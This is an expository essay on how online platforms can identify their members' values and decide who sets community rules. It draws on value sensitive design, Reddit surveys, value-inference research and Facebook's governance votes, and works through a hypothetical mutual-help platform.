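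"Value sensitive design of norms for multi-agent systems" considers three places to look for values that every community should be held to. The first is a general principle, such as the utilitarian instruction to bring about the most good, but such principles are often too abstract to settle a particular case. The second is comparison with settled cases, but any comparison needs a principle for deciding which similarities matter. The paper favors the third, a set of mid-level principles for a particular field, like those doctors use in medical ethics. Each principle creates an obligation that holds unless an equal or stronger one conflicts with it, and designers make it specific by stating who must do what, when and how. People who disagree about the foundations of ethics can often agree at this level. For example, a utilitarian and a follower of Kant may both accept that researchers should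 respect their subjects' autonomy.

The hostel case shows how such a principle can help. Forbidding communities to exclude outsiders would be too crude, because it would also stop the patients' group from admitting only people with the illness and the volunteers who drive them. The owner could instead adopt a narrower principle, that a community may turn people away only for reasons connected with its purpose. The patients' restriction meets this test, because members would not reveal their needs to the whole town. The neighbours' exclusion of the hostel families does not, because the group exists so that people in one town can help each other, and the families live in that town and need help. The group could close to everyone for a while if it were full, but it could not turn people away for being refugees, which has nothing to do with its purpose.

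The neighbours could reply that their purpose was always to help people they already know. The owner would have to judge whether the group really had this purpose or made it up after the vote, perhaps by checking whether the group had admitted other newcomers. The owner would also have to decide whether a group should be free to adopt such a purpose at all. Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge the general problem that people specify and weigh mid-level principles differently. They also let each design team choose its ethical theory, so a team could pick one that gives the answer it already wanted. The team would at least have to name the theory publicly, and the neighbours could then challenge it. The convergence they describe is less reassuring because it is among traditions that go back to Aristotle, Kant and Mill, so it does little to answer the charge of Western bias.

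Jacobs (2020), in *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies*, takes a more definite position by adding the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities to value sensitive design. Nussbaum regards these capabilities as the entitlements of every human being. They include good health, bodily integrity, meaningful and respectful relationships, play, and control over one's political and material environment. A capability is a real opportunity, which requires more than formal permission or the right equipment. Jacobs points out that a woman may own a fitness tracker and live near a park but be unable to use them if women are not safe outdoors alone in her neighbourhood.

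This idea matters for the hostel families even if the owner overturns the vote. If the neighbours send their requests only to trusted contacts, a new family would have an account but nobody to ask for help. An owner who took capabilities seriously would have to check whether newcomers can get help, and perhaps introduce them to a few established members.

Critics call Nussbaum's list paternalistic because a philosopher wrote it for people she had not consulted. Jacobs replies that the items are abstract, that local people are supposed to make them specific, and that Nussbaum leaves the list open to revision. Jacobs recommends the example of Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, who based in-depth interviews on the list and revised it in response. On the model she adopts, though, theorists learn from such research and still build the theory as they judge best. This helps the hostel families,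 because a majority can't remove an item just by disliking it, but it leaves the paternalism objection only partly answered.

### Conflicts without a final ranking

A list of values does not necessarily rank them. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* describes Aimee van Wynsberghe's framework for designing healthcare robots. The framework is built around attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness, and seems to be based on the assumption that applying these values with close attention to the setting will resolve any conflict. Value pluralists doubt that any framework can guarantee this.

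One reason for doubt is the small-improvement argument. Suppose the owner is choosing between strict checks on people who collect children, which favour safety, and light checks, which favour privacy, and cannot say that either is better. If the two were exactly equal in value, a slight improvement to one, such as making the light checks a little quicker to complete, should settle the matter. But most people would be no closer to a decision. The pluralist concludes that the options were never equal, because no common scale measures them both. A sceptic can answer that a scale exists and the owner doesn't know where the options fall on it. The argument doesn't rule this out, but the owner is in much the same practical position either way.

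If the pluralists are right, the neighbours could choose strict checks and the patients light ones without either group making a mistake. Each choice would be acceptable because it serves something that really matters, whereas a relativist would say the community's approval is enough. Pluralists can still condemn a choice that gives up a great deal of one value for very little of another.

The hostel case tests this, because closeness among people who know each other well is a real value. A pluralist has to say that the families' loss outweighs it here. That is plausible, since the families would lose help such as childcare and hospital visits, while the neighbours could keep their old friendships after admitting the families. But this is a judgement about one case, and people who weigh the two losses differently will want to know why the owner's judgement should prevail.

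### Agreeing on how to choose

Proceduralists try to answer this by giving everyone a fair part in the decision. In *Refining Value Sensitive Design*, Cenci and Cawthorne (2020) base this approach on the work of the economist Amartya Sen, who also thinks in terms of capabilities but declines to fix a universal list. They object to lists like Nussbaum's because theorists draw them up without the people who will live with the results. They want designers, companies, public authorities and local communities to choose and rank the values together in open debate.

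Cenci and Cawthorne's example is a drone that carried medical supplies and blood samples between the city of Pucallpa and a remote village in the Peruvian Amazon. They identified the values behind the original drone and redesigned it to serve those values better. They conclude that engineers can build values into a machine, but that this doesn't settle whose values those should be. In their view, an ethical design also has to reflect the point of view of the people it serves.

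They deny that this amounts to relativism, because people have to give one another reasons and can change their minds, so a community's existing opinions are not final. But they assume that people reasoning together can reach agreement, which is in doubt when communities disagree deeply. They raise a similar doubt about someone else's study of a contested technology in the Netherlands, in which all the stakeholders seemed to share the same values. They think this result would be hard to reproduce in larger or less homogeneous societies.

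In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, asks which principles AI systems should follow when people disagree about morality. His answer applies equally well to the rules of a platform. He looks for principles that people could accept as fair despite their disagreements, rather than for the one true moral theory. He considers three ways of finding such principles, the first two of which come from the American philosopher John Rawls.

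**Overlapping consensus** is agreement on principles among people who have different reasons for accepting them. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights, which people have defended from within several religious and philosophical traditions. On the platform, a Christian, a socialist and a Confucian might all accept that nobody should lose access to help because they are ill. Such a consensus is more stable than a bargain, because nobody is waiting for a chance to abandon it. But it covers only what people already have some reason to accept. Excluding the hostel families may well violate human rights, but human rights give little guidance on whether requesters should rate their helpers. And if some of the 170 neighbours accept no principle that protects refugees, the consensus does not include those neighbours.

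**The veil of ignorance** is a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be. Someone who might be a refugee in the hostel would think hard before allowing the neighbours to exclude refugees. This brings the interests of the weak into the decision even if they have no vote.

The result depends on how cautious the choosers are. Suppose the proposed limit on monthly requests for help benefits each of the 200 neighbours by one unit and harms each of the 40 patients by four. A person behind the veil has a five in six chance of being a neighbour and a one in six chance of being a patient. The expected gain is 5/6 × 1 − 1/6 × 4, or 1/6 of a unit, so a person who goes by the average accepts the limit. The economist John Harsanyi thought this was the right way to choose. Rawls thought that people choosing the basic principles of a society should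 protect whoever would end up worst off, and a person who reasoned that way about the limit would reject it.

**Social choice** combines people's actual views into a collective decision, by voting or another method. Its advantage is that people really take part, whereas the veil of ignorance is only a thought experiment. However, the neighbours have already held a vote, and votes also reflect people's prejudices.

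### Whether a fair procedure is neutral

Each of these procedures favours some communities over others. Open debate suits people who are articulate, have spare time and don't mind disagreeing in public. A patient undergoing treatment may not have the energy for it, and in a community that values harmony, contradicting an elder at a meeting may do more harm than losing the argument. Giving each person one vote assumes that individuals decide, but a community in which families decide together might want one vote per household. Cenci and Cawthorne recommend deliberation partly because it respects autonomy and self-determination, so a community that gives those values little weight has less reason to accept it.

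Some of this bias is easy to reduce. The owner can take written comments, hold separate meetings for patients, or let a relative speak for someone who is too ill. Other biases are part of the procedure. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls accepted that it is impracticable for political institutions to affect every way of life equally, and asked only that they not set out to favour one. He also acknowledged that his principles of justice express substantive values. Fairness in his sense assumes that people are free and equal, so someone who believes that refugees count for less will not find it neutral.

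Proceduralists have to make a value judgement about the hostel families. If only members of the neighbours' group may deliberate, they can decide carefully, courteously and unanimously to exclude the families. Cenci and Cawthorne would include the families, since they want as many of the affected people as possible to take part. The veil of ignorance protects the families only if the people choosing might turn out to be among them. The procedure can't settle whether the families count, so in each case someone has to decide that they do before it begins.

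Proceduralism therefore depends on at least one value that holds for every community: the people a rule affects have a claim to consideration, whether or not the people who wrote the rule like them. This is a thin form of universalism. It does not settle how often the neighbours must help, how private the patients' group should be, or what else belongs in a common minimum. It does give the owner a reason to suspend the vote until the hostel families have been heard. The 170 neighbours can fairly say that the owner is not being neutral, and the owner would do better to admit this and defend the principle than to present the procedure as a way of avoiding the question.

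## How can a platform find out what its members value?

An owner who pauses the neighbours' vote to hear from the hostel families still has to find out what everyone involved cares about, and the obvious way is to ask them. Researchers have done this on a large scale on Reddit, a site made up of many thousands of communities ("subreddits"), each with its own topic, rules and volunteer moderators.

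### What Reddit's members say they value

Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2021), in *Making Online Communities ‘Better’*, collected values in members' own words. They recruited 212 people, mostly through advertisements on the site, and asked what was best about each community they belonged to and what they would improve. The researchers split the answers, which covered 627 communities, into 1,481 separate thoughts. They sorted the first 301 into categories, then checked the other 1,180 and found that all of them fitted.

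The resulting taxonomy has 29 values in nine groups: quality of content, engagement with other members, size, participation and inclusion, diversity, moderation, norms, technical features and trust. Almost half of the thoughts concerned the quality of content, and fewer than 3% concerned trust. Weld and colleagues warn against treating these frequencies as a measure of importance. Someone who joined a community to look at snails will naturally mention its content, but may not think about trust until somebody breaks it. The categories also don't record which direction members prefer, so "size" includes both members who want their community to grow and members who like it small. The 29 values don't include balanced give and take, which is what the single mothers on uHelp meant by fairness.

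In *What Makes Online Communities ‘Better’?*, Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022) then turned the taxonomy into a questionnaire about nine values: quality of content, variety of content, diversity of people, trust, engagement, inclusion, size, democracy (members' input into moderators' decisions) and safety (the absence of offensive or harassing behaviour). In mid-2021, 2,769 users answered it for 2,151 communities. They ranked the nine values by importance, rated the current state of each on an 11-point scale, and said whether the community should focus on it more, less or about as much as now. Asking all three questions helps because a member can think safety very important and still want no change if the community is already safe.

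Quality of content most often came first, and size and democracy usually came last, but communities differed a great deal. On an 8-point scale, news communities placed trust 2.62 points higher than meme-sharing communities did. Safety came first in 171 communities and last in 176.

Members of the same community also disagreed with each other, especially about how safe the community was. Weld and colleagues measured disagreement by how far each answer was from the community's average. For the current state of safety, the typical distance was 2.67 points, which was 47.4% higher than the 1.81 points for the other values. Disagreement about the importance of safety was only 13.3% higher than for the other values, and members largely agreed on whether to change the community's safety.

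They think people who have suffered harassment probably see their community as less safe than everyone else does. If so, an average can hide the ratings of the people a safety rule is meant to protect. Suppose 36 of the 40 patients on the mutual-help platform rate its safety at 9 out of 10, and the other four, who have had frightening experiences with drivers, rate it at 2. The average is 8.3, so an owner who looks only at averages will conclude that patients feel safe.

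The survey also compared moderators with other members of the same communities. Asked whether their community should become less democratic (−1) or more democratic (+1), moderators averaged 0.15 and other members 0.35. This gap is reported as moderators wanting their communities to be 56.7% less democratic than other members do, though the average moderator still wanted slightly more democracy. Among those who wanted less democracy, there were 2.15 times as many moderators as other members. An owner who asks only the moderators what a community values will therefore get a skewed answer, and so will researchers who infer its values from its rules or from the posts its moderators remove.

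### How far to trust the surveys

The researchers recruited volunteers through advertisements, private messages, messages to moderators and a subreddit for surveys. Reddit doesn't let advertisers target communities devoted to pornography and some other controversial topics, so the survey probably under-represents them. It also left out people who had tried a community and quit. Newcomers who distrusted a community may already have left, which may partly explain why people in their first year on Reddit rated their communities 0.74 points more trustworthy than did people who had been there for at least five years.

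Weld and colleagues calculated that a community's average stabilizes at about 15 responses, and set this as the minimum for their analyses. Yet only 404 of the 2,151 communities had three or more responses. The counts of communities that put safety first or last therefore almost certainly include many whose ranking came from only one or two people. The comparisons between news and meme communities, or between moderators and members, are more reliable than claims about any single community because they pool many communities.

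Since surveys are expensive, the researchers tested whether an owner could use public facts instead, such as a community's age and number of contributors. They trained a statistical model on these facts to distinguish the communities that scored highest on a value from those that scored lowest. Its average score was 0.667, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.936 on how large members thought their community was, which is unsurprising because the number of contributors was one of its inputs. It did no better than guessing on the importance and current state of safety.

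In later work, *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (Weld, Leibmann and colleagues, 2024), the group classified the sentiment of members' public comments about their moderators. Members thought better of moderators who were active in the community before their appointment and stayed active afterwards. Strict rule enforcement was associated with more favourable views of moderators in some kinds of community, such as news, than in others. This method can cover far more communities than a questionnaire, but it misses members who never discuss their moderators in public.

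A platform can also look at what its members reward. *The Language of Approval* (2025) compares the features of comments that attract upvotes with what Reddit users say they value, and finds that the two broadly agree. The communities' written rules were less informative, since none of them explained how to make a contribution that others would welcome. Software may also have trouble predicting what members will reward. *VASTU* (2026) reports that language models given a community's description and a list of general human values struggled to predict whether a comment would be in the top 5% for upvotes.

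### Identifying the values at stake

Computer scientists call the task of finding out what members value "value inference". *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides it into identifying the values relevant to a decision, estimating how each person ranks them, and combining the rankings. Combining the rankings is a large problem of its own.

Identifying the values relevant to a particular decision is more useful than relying on a ready-made list, such as the ten basic values of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which include tradition, security and self-direction. For example, a council planning wind turbines would learn more from asking residents whether they would give up some of the view for energy independence than from asking whether they prefer security to self-direction.

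Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022), in *What values should an agent align with?*, propose Axies, a method for listing the values relevant to a particular decision. It starts from opinions that people have already written. The researchers tried it on 59,461 Dutch opinions about lifting Covid-19 restrictions and 3,221 about energy policy in the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân.

The 59,461 opinions are too many to read carefully, so Axies selects which ones to show. Software converts each opinion into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. It then shows an annotator the opinion least similar to both the opinions the group has already seen and the values the annotator has already noted. The annotator names any value behind the opinion, adds keywords, and continues until new opinions no longer change the list. Annotators took a little over an hour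 on average. Three annotators then merge their lists. The software presents the most similar pair of values first, and the annotators decide whether to combine them, reword them or leave them alone. Finally, they write down what someone who holds each value is trying to achieve.

Two groups of three did this separately for each topic. On Covid-19, both found autonomy and some version of safety, economic security and enjoyment, but one group listed "nuclear family" where the other listed "belonging to a group". Online workers then applied both lists to the same 100 opinions. Liscio and colleagues consider the lists consistent because each value in one overlapped with at least one value in the other. This is a lenient test, since a single shared opinion counts as overlap. A person who lives alone and relies on friends might answer a questionnaire very differently depending on which group's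 list it used.

The online workers agreed with each other more when they labelled opinions with the Axies values than with Schwartz's, although agreement was low in both cases. The six annotators were also unusual in that they all did research related to values, lived in the Netherlands and were between 20 and 35. These six people decided which values were expressed in the opinions of thousands of citizens. In their 2023 paper, Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that the method involves the public only passively. An owner who used Axies on members' feedback could partly fix this with little effort by showing members the draft list and asking what is missing or badly named.

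### Estimating each person's priorities

Once a platform has a list of values, it needs to work out how much each one matters to each member. Members' choices provide some evidence, but *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) points out that different values can lead to the same behaviour. Someone may install solar panels to protect the climate, to save money, or both.

*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines choices with the reasons people give for them. It uses the consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, where 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six energy policies and could explain their choices. In the simplest version of the method, a value's score for each person is the total points that person gave to the policies the value supports. The researchers decided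 which values support which policies by looking at the reasons given by participants as a whole.

Suppose someone gives the six policies 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points.

| Value | Policies it supports | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | All six | 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 + 0 + 20 | 100 |
| Cooperation | 1, 2, 3 and 6 | 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 | 80 |
| Nature and landscape | 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 | 10 + 20 + 20 + 0 + 20 | 70 |
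| Leadership | 1, 2 and 3 | 10 + 20 + 30 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 1, 2 and 5 | 10 + 20 + 0 | 30 |

The table also shows the problem with relying on choices alone. Cost-effectiveness supports every policy, so it gets 100 points from everyone and comes first or joint first, however people divide their points.

To correct this, Liscio and colleagues borrow an idea from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when you decide what to do. If a value influenced a choice, it should appear in the person's explanation. Suppose the participant's only explanation for giving 30 points to policy 3, which leaves energy to the market, is the hope that residents will work together. Liscio and colleagues then assume that cost-effectiveness was not this person's reason for supporting policy 3, and subtract those 30 points from the cost-effectiveness score.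 That score falls to 70, and cooperation, still at 80, moves into first place.

Two human judges then read participants' choices and reasons and compared pairs of values. Where the judges agreed, the full method matched them 2.64 times as well as choices alone did. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the judges had read the written reasons, which gave an advantage to a method that prioritizes reasons. Using the reasons alone did almost as well as the full method. The judges also agreed on only 45% of the pairs that both ranked, and nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right.

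### When choices and reasons conflict

A neighbour on the mutual-help platform might say that solidarity matters most and then decline every request. Perhaps the neighbour likes to sound generous, works nights, or uses "solidarity" to mean something that has little to do with favours such as driving people to hospital. Giving priority to either stated reasons or behaviour could therefore lead to a mistake about what the neighbour values.

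Liscio and colleagues suggest following up with members, starting with those whose choices and reasons conflict most. They simulated this by giving their classification software the correct labels for those participants' reasons. The software improved no faster than when they picked participants at random, partly because the method tended to select people who had written very little. But that result is about training the software efficiently. A member whose priorities the software got wrong still has a good reason to want a correction, whether or not it improves anyone else's results.

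Liscio and colleagues imagine such a conversation in a consultation on Covid-19 rules. Software detects that a participant called Amber seems to rank values very differently from the public. The list of values may lack one she cares about, or the software may have misinterpreted what she did, so it asks her, for example, why she voted for a particular proposal. She might also simply disagree with most people. In that case the difference should stay in the record, so that the software doesn't talk people out of the values it is meant to identify.

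### Learning what a value means from comparisons

All this assumes that someone has already decided which options serve which values. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to learn that too. They first give the software pairs of options, each labelled to show which option better serves a given value, such as which of two car journeys is more sustainable. From many such pairs, the software learns to score any journey on that value. It then observes which journeys a driver takes and estimates the weight the driver gives each value.

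In one example, a route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. Scores closer to zero are better. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route totals 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway totals 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. The driver therefore takes the motorway, which is slower but greener, despite caring more about efficiency.

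This makes it risky to infer a person's main value from what they choose. If efficiency has *w* times the weight of sustainability, the city scores −1.8*w* − 2.0 and the motorway −2.1*w* − 1.2, so the motorway scores higher whenever *w* is below about 2.7. A driver who takes it might care only about fuel, or might care two and a half times as much about time as about fuel. Observing the driver choose between other pairs of routes would narrow the range of possible weights. The weights also depend on the units, so a weight of 2 means little until we know how efficiency is measured.

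Comparisons are useful because people can often say which of two options is fairer even if they can't define fairness. But Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that everyone in the society understands each value roughly the same way. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail, citing uHelp's two definitions of fairness. If the owner mixed comparisons from the single mothers with comparisons from the group that supported older people, the software would learn a blend that neither group recognised. It would be safer to learn the meaning separately for each community and then check whether the results match. So far the researchers have tested the method on two simulations, one about firefighters and one based on Shanghai's roads, so it is unclear how well it handles real people's inconsistent choices.

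### Values that people discover when they have to act

People can answer a questionnaire about their values sincerely and still be wrong. Liscio and colleagues argue that general questions about values often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers, and that people can often express their values only in concrete situations. For example, someone who has always put freedom before safety may put safety first in a pandemic.

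If the owner asks the patients whether requesters should rate helpers, most may say yes, since it sounds sensible. They may think differently after a volunteer gets a low rating for cancelling during a relapse. The owner could describe such a case beforehand and ask whether the next requester should see the rating. The owner could also ask again a few months after the rule takes effect, when members have some experience of it.

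People can also misreport their values on purpose. If the neighbours know the results will determine the rule about newcomers, some may exaggerate how much they care about safety. Questions about specific cases reduce this problem only a little, because a determined person can exaggerate in those answers too.

### Members who say nothing

Methods that rely on what people write work less well for people who write little. In Súdwest-Fryslân, 500 of the 1,376 participants gave no reasons. The method could estimate their priorities only from their points, so cost-effectiveness came first or joint first for all of them, whatever they believed. If the owner then added up everyone's priorities, these 500 people would appear to agree about what mattered most, even though they hadn't explained their choices.

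People may write a lot without mentioning their values. *Values in the Wild* (2025), an analysis of conversations with the AI model Claude, found no explicitly stated human values in 54.9% of them. People asking for help with a task have little reason to explain what they care about, and the same is probably true of someone asking to borrow a ladder.

The people who stay silent on the mutual-help platform are unlikely to be a random sample. The sickest patients may be too tired to fill in a form, members who struggle with the language may avoid writing, and the hostel families have no history on the platform because the neighbours have kept them out. More data from the active members will not correct this bias. The owner could compare those who answered with the whole membership, telephone a random sample of those who didn't, and visit the hostel. Until then, it is better to record a silent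 member's values as unknown than to assign them the average.

### Are preferences too thin?

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that recording only what members prefer leaves out too much, although it could help a platform avoid many of these difficulties. A preference shows that someone ranks one option above another, but the ranking may come from a value, an impulse, an addiction or pressure from other people. A member who accepts every request for help may love helping or may fear a bad rating, and the record looks the same in either case.

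They also object that preferences contain no reasons. If one group ranks free speech above moderation and another does the opposite, each can give arguments, and the other might accept some of them. A list of preferences leaves these arguments out, so the disagreement looks like a difference in taste. Without the reasons, it is also hard to know how to apply a value to a new case.

Economists have tried to correct preferences, for instance by leaving out choices influenced by addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody must then decide which choices to leave out, and can't do so from the preferences alone. They don't think collecting plain-text statements would work either, because people tend to offer political slogans.

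One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which specify what form a value must take without deciding which values people should hold. An example is an interview method by Klingefjord and colleagues, in which a language model asks people how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing their words, such as whether the words were kind or supportive, instead of recording "pro-life" or "pro-choice". The owner of the mutual-help platform could similarly ask the neighbours what they would pay attention to when a stranger wanted to join. Some might mention whether the stranger would return favours or could safely look after a child. A vote of 170 to 30 doesn't reveal these worries, which the owner can do something about.

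Preferences still have considerable advantages. Kidney exchanges and systems for assigning children to schools already use them, whereas Edelman and colleagues describe their own alternative as "still mostly theoretical". Preferences also let people keep their reasons private. A patient should be able to refuse a lift from a particular neighbour without explaining why.

More importantly, a record of preferences gives the owner less room for interpretation. If owners may disregard choices that came from habit or social pressure, they can disregard inconvenient choices too. Thick models have a similar problem, because someone has to decide what counts as a value. In one version that Edelman and colleagues discuss, acquiring wealth does not count because it is only a means to something else. A member deeply in debt might reasonably object. Members can also easily confirm that they chose one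 rule over another, but it is much harder to check whether an interviewer or software has identified their motives correctly.

The owner can use both kinds of record. Reasons help most when the owner is drafting the options, and preferences help once members have real options to compare. Suppose the neighbours favour the limit of one request a month for people who never volunteer and, when asked why, say that the same three people do all the driving. A rota would solve that problem without cutting the patients off from help, and the owner could then ask both groups whether they prefer it to the limit.

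## Who should have the final say over the rules?

If the neighbours prefer the limit on requests and the patients prefer the rota, more surveys will not produce a rule, so somebody has to decide. On most platforms the owner does, because the owner controls the software, but that control does not by itself give the owner the right to decide.

### Grounds for a say

Suppose the mutual-help platform is considering a rule that anyone who collects a child from school must first upload proof of identity and a certificate showing no record of violence. At least six groups have some claim to decide whether to adopt it.

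| Who | Ground of the claim | What they have at stake in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Ownership and liability | Pays for the checks, and may have to pay damages if a helper harms a child |
| Engineers | Expertise | Know how often the checks will go wrong and how safely the platform can store the documents |
| Moderators | Labour | Will deal with every helper who disputes a rejection |
| Members | Being subject to the rule | Must hand over documents or stop collecting children |
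| People affected | Bearing the harm | Children may come to harm if the checks fail |
| Public authorities | Law | May require such checks, or forbid the platform to keep criminal records |

Ownership normally lets people decide what happens to their property, including their servers, but it is a weaker basis for deciding how two neighbours may treat each other. Liability is a better argument for the owner's authority, since a company that may have to compensate an injured child can reasonably refuse to run the service without checks.

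Engineers can tell everyone that the software will wrongly reject one helper in fifty, but their training doesn't equip them to judge whether rejecting that many is acceptable to keep out someone dangerous.

Moderators have a claim because the platform depends on their work, which on Reddit is mostly unpaid. That gives them some bargaining power, but it is limited. In June 2023 they closed thousands of communities to protest against new charges for outside software that used Reddit's data. Reddit kept the charges and warned moderators that it could replace them if they didn't reopen. Doing the work can also give people a reason to keep control of decisions, which may be why Reddit's moderators were less keen than other members on more democracy.

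The members' claim rests on the democratic principle that people should have a say in the rules they live under. It is strongest when a rule affects all of them alike. This rule mostly affects people who collect children, and a majority who never do so could vote for strict checks that they would not have to go through themselves.

The children have the most to lose, but a five-year-old can't vote, and it isn't obvious who should represent them. Public authorities can protect people outside the platform because they answer to a wider electorate. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires platforms to consider users' fundamental rights when enforcing their terms. But laws are general, so a child protection law may require the certificate without settling whether a parent should rate the helper afterwards.

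These grounds support different kinds of say. Engineers are entitled to be heard because of their expertise, while those who are liable may be justified in having a veto. People who bear the harm should at least be able to complain and get an answer.

### Conscientious design and the train tickets

*Ethical Online AI Systems through Conscientious Design* (Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that divides authority among several of these groups. Teams using the method, which builds on value sensitive design, check their list of values against three categories. Thoroughness covers technical quality, such as reliability and security. Mindfulness covers effects on people, such as demands on their attention, that designers tend to overlook. Responsibility covers the system's effects on its owner, its users and outsiders, including who is liable when something goes wrong.

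The method has three kinds of direct stakeholder: the owner, the engineer and the users. In Easyrider, an imaginary ticketing service, the railway owns the platform and wants to fill its trains. The users are passengers, who want cheap, convenient tickets, and travel agencies, which want to resell tickets at a profit. Noriega and colleagues give each kind of stakeholder the lead at a different stage.

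1. **Commissioning.** The railway starts the process by stating its goals and values. One of these is an adequate return on its investment, which it might judge by whether between 60% and 80% of the seats in a carriage are occupied.
2. **Building.** The engineer interprets the railway's values, finds out what the users value, and turns both into a specification. Passengers want flexibility, for example, so the engineer might count late sales and treat a share above 10% as a sign of success.
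3. **Launch.** The railway decides whether to deploy the service, and its values take priority.
4. **Evaluation and updating.** Users' values now take precedence, because the service succeeds only if people use it. The engineer then prepares a new version, and the railway decides whether to release it.

Whoever proposes a value also leads in interpreting it, so the passengers would say what counts as flexibility. The engineer has the final word on some technical matters, such as whether the system is stable and hard to corrupt. Engineers also have a professional duty to the railway and the users, and can't consider their work mindful until both agree that the system properly reflects their values. But the engineer can't stop the railway from releasing the new version while passengers still object.

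When the parties disagree, they go back through the earlier steps. They might measure something the dissatisfied party cares about, change the weights of some values, or accept a lower standard on one of them. If someone has to decide whether the overall balance is good enough, the owner does, because it is responsible for commissioning, updating and maintaining the service.

Noriega and colleagues define indirect stakeholders as having no part in these decisions. In Easyrider, they include the banks that handle payments, the authorities that regulate the railway, and to some extent the people of the cities it serves. Their interests are considered under the heading of responsibility, and the service must also be compatible with its legal and social surroundings. Someone who lives beside the track therefore has to rely on the railway to act responsibly or on a regulator to step in. The regulator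 has no part in the design but can overrule the railway by law, so the owner has the final say only over what the law leaves open.

### Is the owner's last word justified?

The owner should make some of the decisions because it is responsible for the service. Passengers might like very low fares and half-empty carriages, but the railway has to remain solvent, and if passengers could outvote it on fares, the service might soon shut down. People also know whom to hold to account when there is one decision-maker.

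This argument doesn't apply to every rule, though. Suppose agencies buy up the last seats on popular trains and resell them at twice the price, and passengers ask for a cap on resale prices. The railway earns the same from those seats either way. Under conscientious design, it could still refuse the cap to avoid annoying the agencies, because the passengers' values take precedence when everyone evaluates the service but not when the railway decides what to release.

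Owners often reply that dissatisfied users can leave. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a passenger who can buy a ticket elsewhere, but much less so for a patient on the mutual-help platform, who would lose drivers who know the way to the clinic and have earned the patient's trust over months. It doesn't apply to a child at the school gate, who never joined the platform.

Owners can also take back power they have shared. Noriega and colleagues describe how the company behind the online game League of Legends first let selected players judge complaints about abusive behaviour. It then replaced these players with automated penalties, which critics found opaque, and later let teammates reward each other for good conduct. Players have helped apply the rules, but the company still decides what counts as breaking them.

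The owner's final say would be easier to defend if it covered only the matters for which the owner is responsible. The owner could veto rules that threatened the platform's solvency, safety or legal compliance, and would have to explain each veto. Other rules would need the members' approval. Outsiders could object and receive an answer, and someone independent would review the decision if the harm was serious. Owners could abuse this arrangement by describing any unwelcome rule as a threat to solvency, and a small platform run by volunteers might struggle to find a reviewer.

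Who owns the platform also matters. If the federation of single-parent families that helped create uHelp owned it outright, and the federation elected its officials, parents who disliked a decision could vote those officials out, a power Easyrider's passengers don't have over the railway.

### Facebook's votes

In February 2009, Facebook announced that users would vote on a statement of principles and new terms of use, and that it would follow the result if more than 30% of active users took part (Facebook, 2009). If users approved the terms, later changes would also go to a vote when enough people commented on them. By 2012 the threshold was more than 7,000 comments, according to *Facebook Users Force Vote on Privacy Changes* (2012) by EPIC, an American privacy organisation. EPIC reported that proposed changes to Facebook's privacy policy had drawn 10,500 comments in English, and that a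 campaign group had generated 30,000 more on the German version.

| Vote | Votes cast | Turnout | What voters wanted | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | More than 600,000 | About 0.3% of 200 million | Nearly three quarters favoured the new terms | Adopted the new terms |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | About 0.04% of more than 900 million | 87% wanted to keep the old terms | Adopted the new terms |
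| December 2012 | 668,872 | Just under 0.07% of about a billion | 88% wanted to keep the old terms | Adopted the new terms |

None of the votes came near the threshold. In 2009 Facebook's general counsel said that the company would adopt the new terms anyway, subject to an audit of the count, and would consider lowering the threshold, as ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reported. The threshold was still 30% three years later. Facebook called the result of the June 2012 vote advisory and announced that the changes would go ahead, in a statement reproduced in Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*. The December proposals included abolishing the votes, and the new terms left out the voting clause, as ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012) explained. Keeping the clause would have required around 300 million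 people to vote, about 450 times as many as did.

Oxford Internet Institute's *your voice your vote* describes the June vote as a farce, partly because Facebook did not inform users the way a state informs its voters, and partly because it had designed a quorum that users would not reach. Poor publicity can't be the main explanation for the low turnout. Schrage (2012), a Facebook vice president, wrote in *Our Site Governance Vote* that the company had promoted the December vote by email and in users' news feeds, and turnout was still tiny. The complaint about the quorum is harder to answer. Facebook may have believed in 2009 that 30% was attainable, but after the first vote it had good reason to think it was not.

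A quorum is meant to stop a small, untypical group from deciding for everyone. But at Facebook, where the company decided if turnout fell short, voters got their way only when they agreed with the company. Under such a rule, anyone who ignores the email about the vote in effect supports whatever the owner wants.

Turnout was also a poor test of whether the result reflected what Facebook's users wanted. A random sample of a few thousand users would have shown this fairly accurately, but the 668,872 people who chose to vote may have differed from those who didn't.

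A public authority could constrain Facebook without a quorum. After complaints from EPIC and others, the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a settlement that barred the company from changing privacy settings without users' affirmative consent. This also protected people who disagreed with the majority, because each user could refuse a change.

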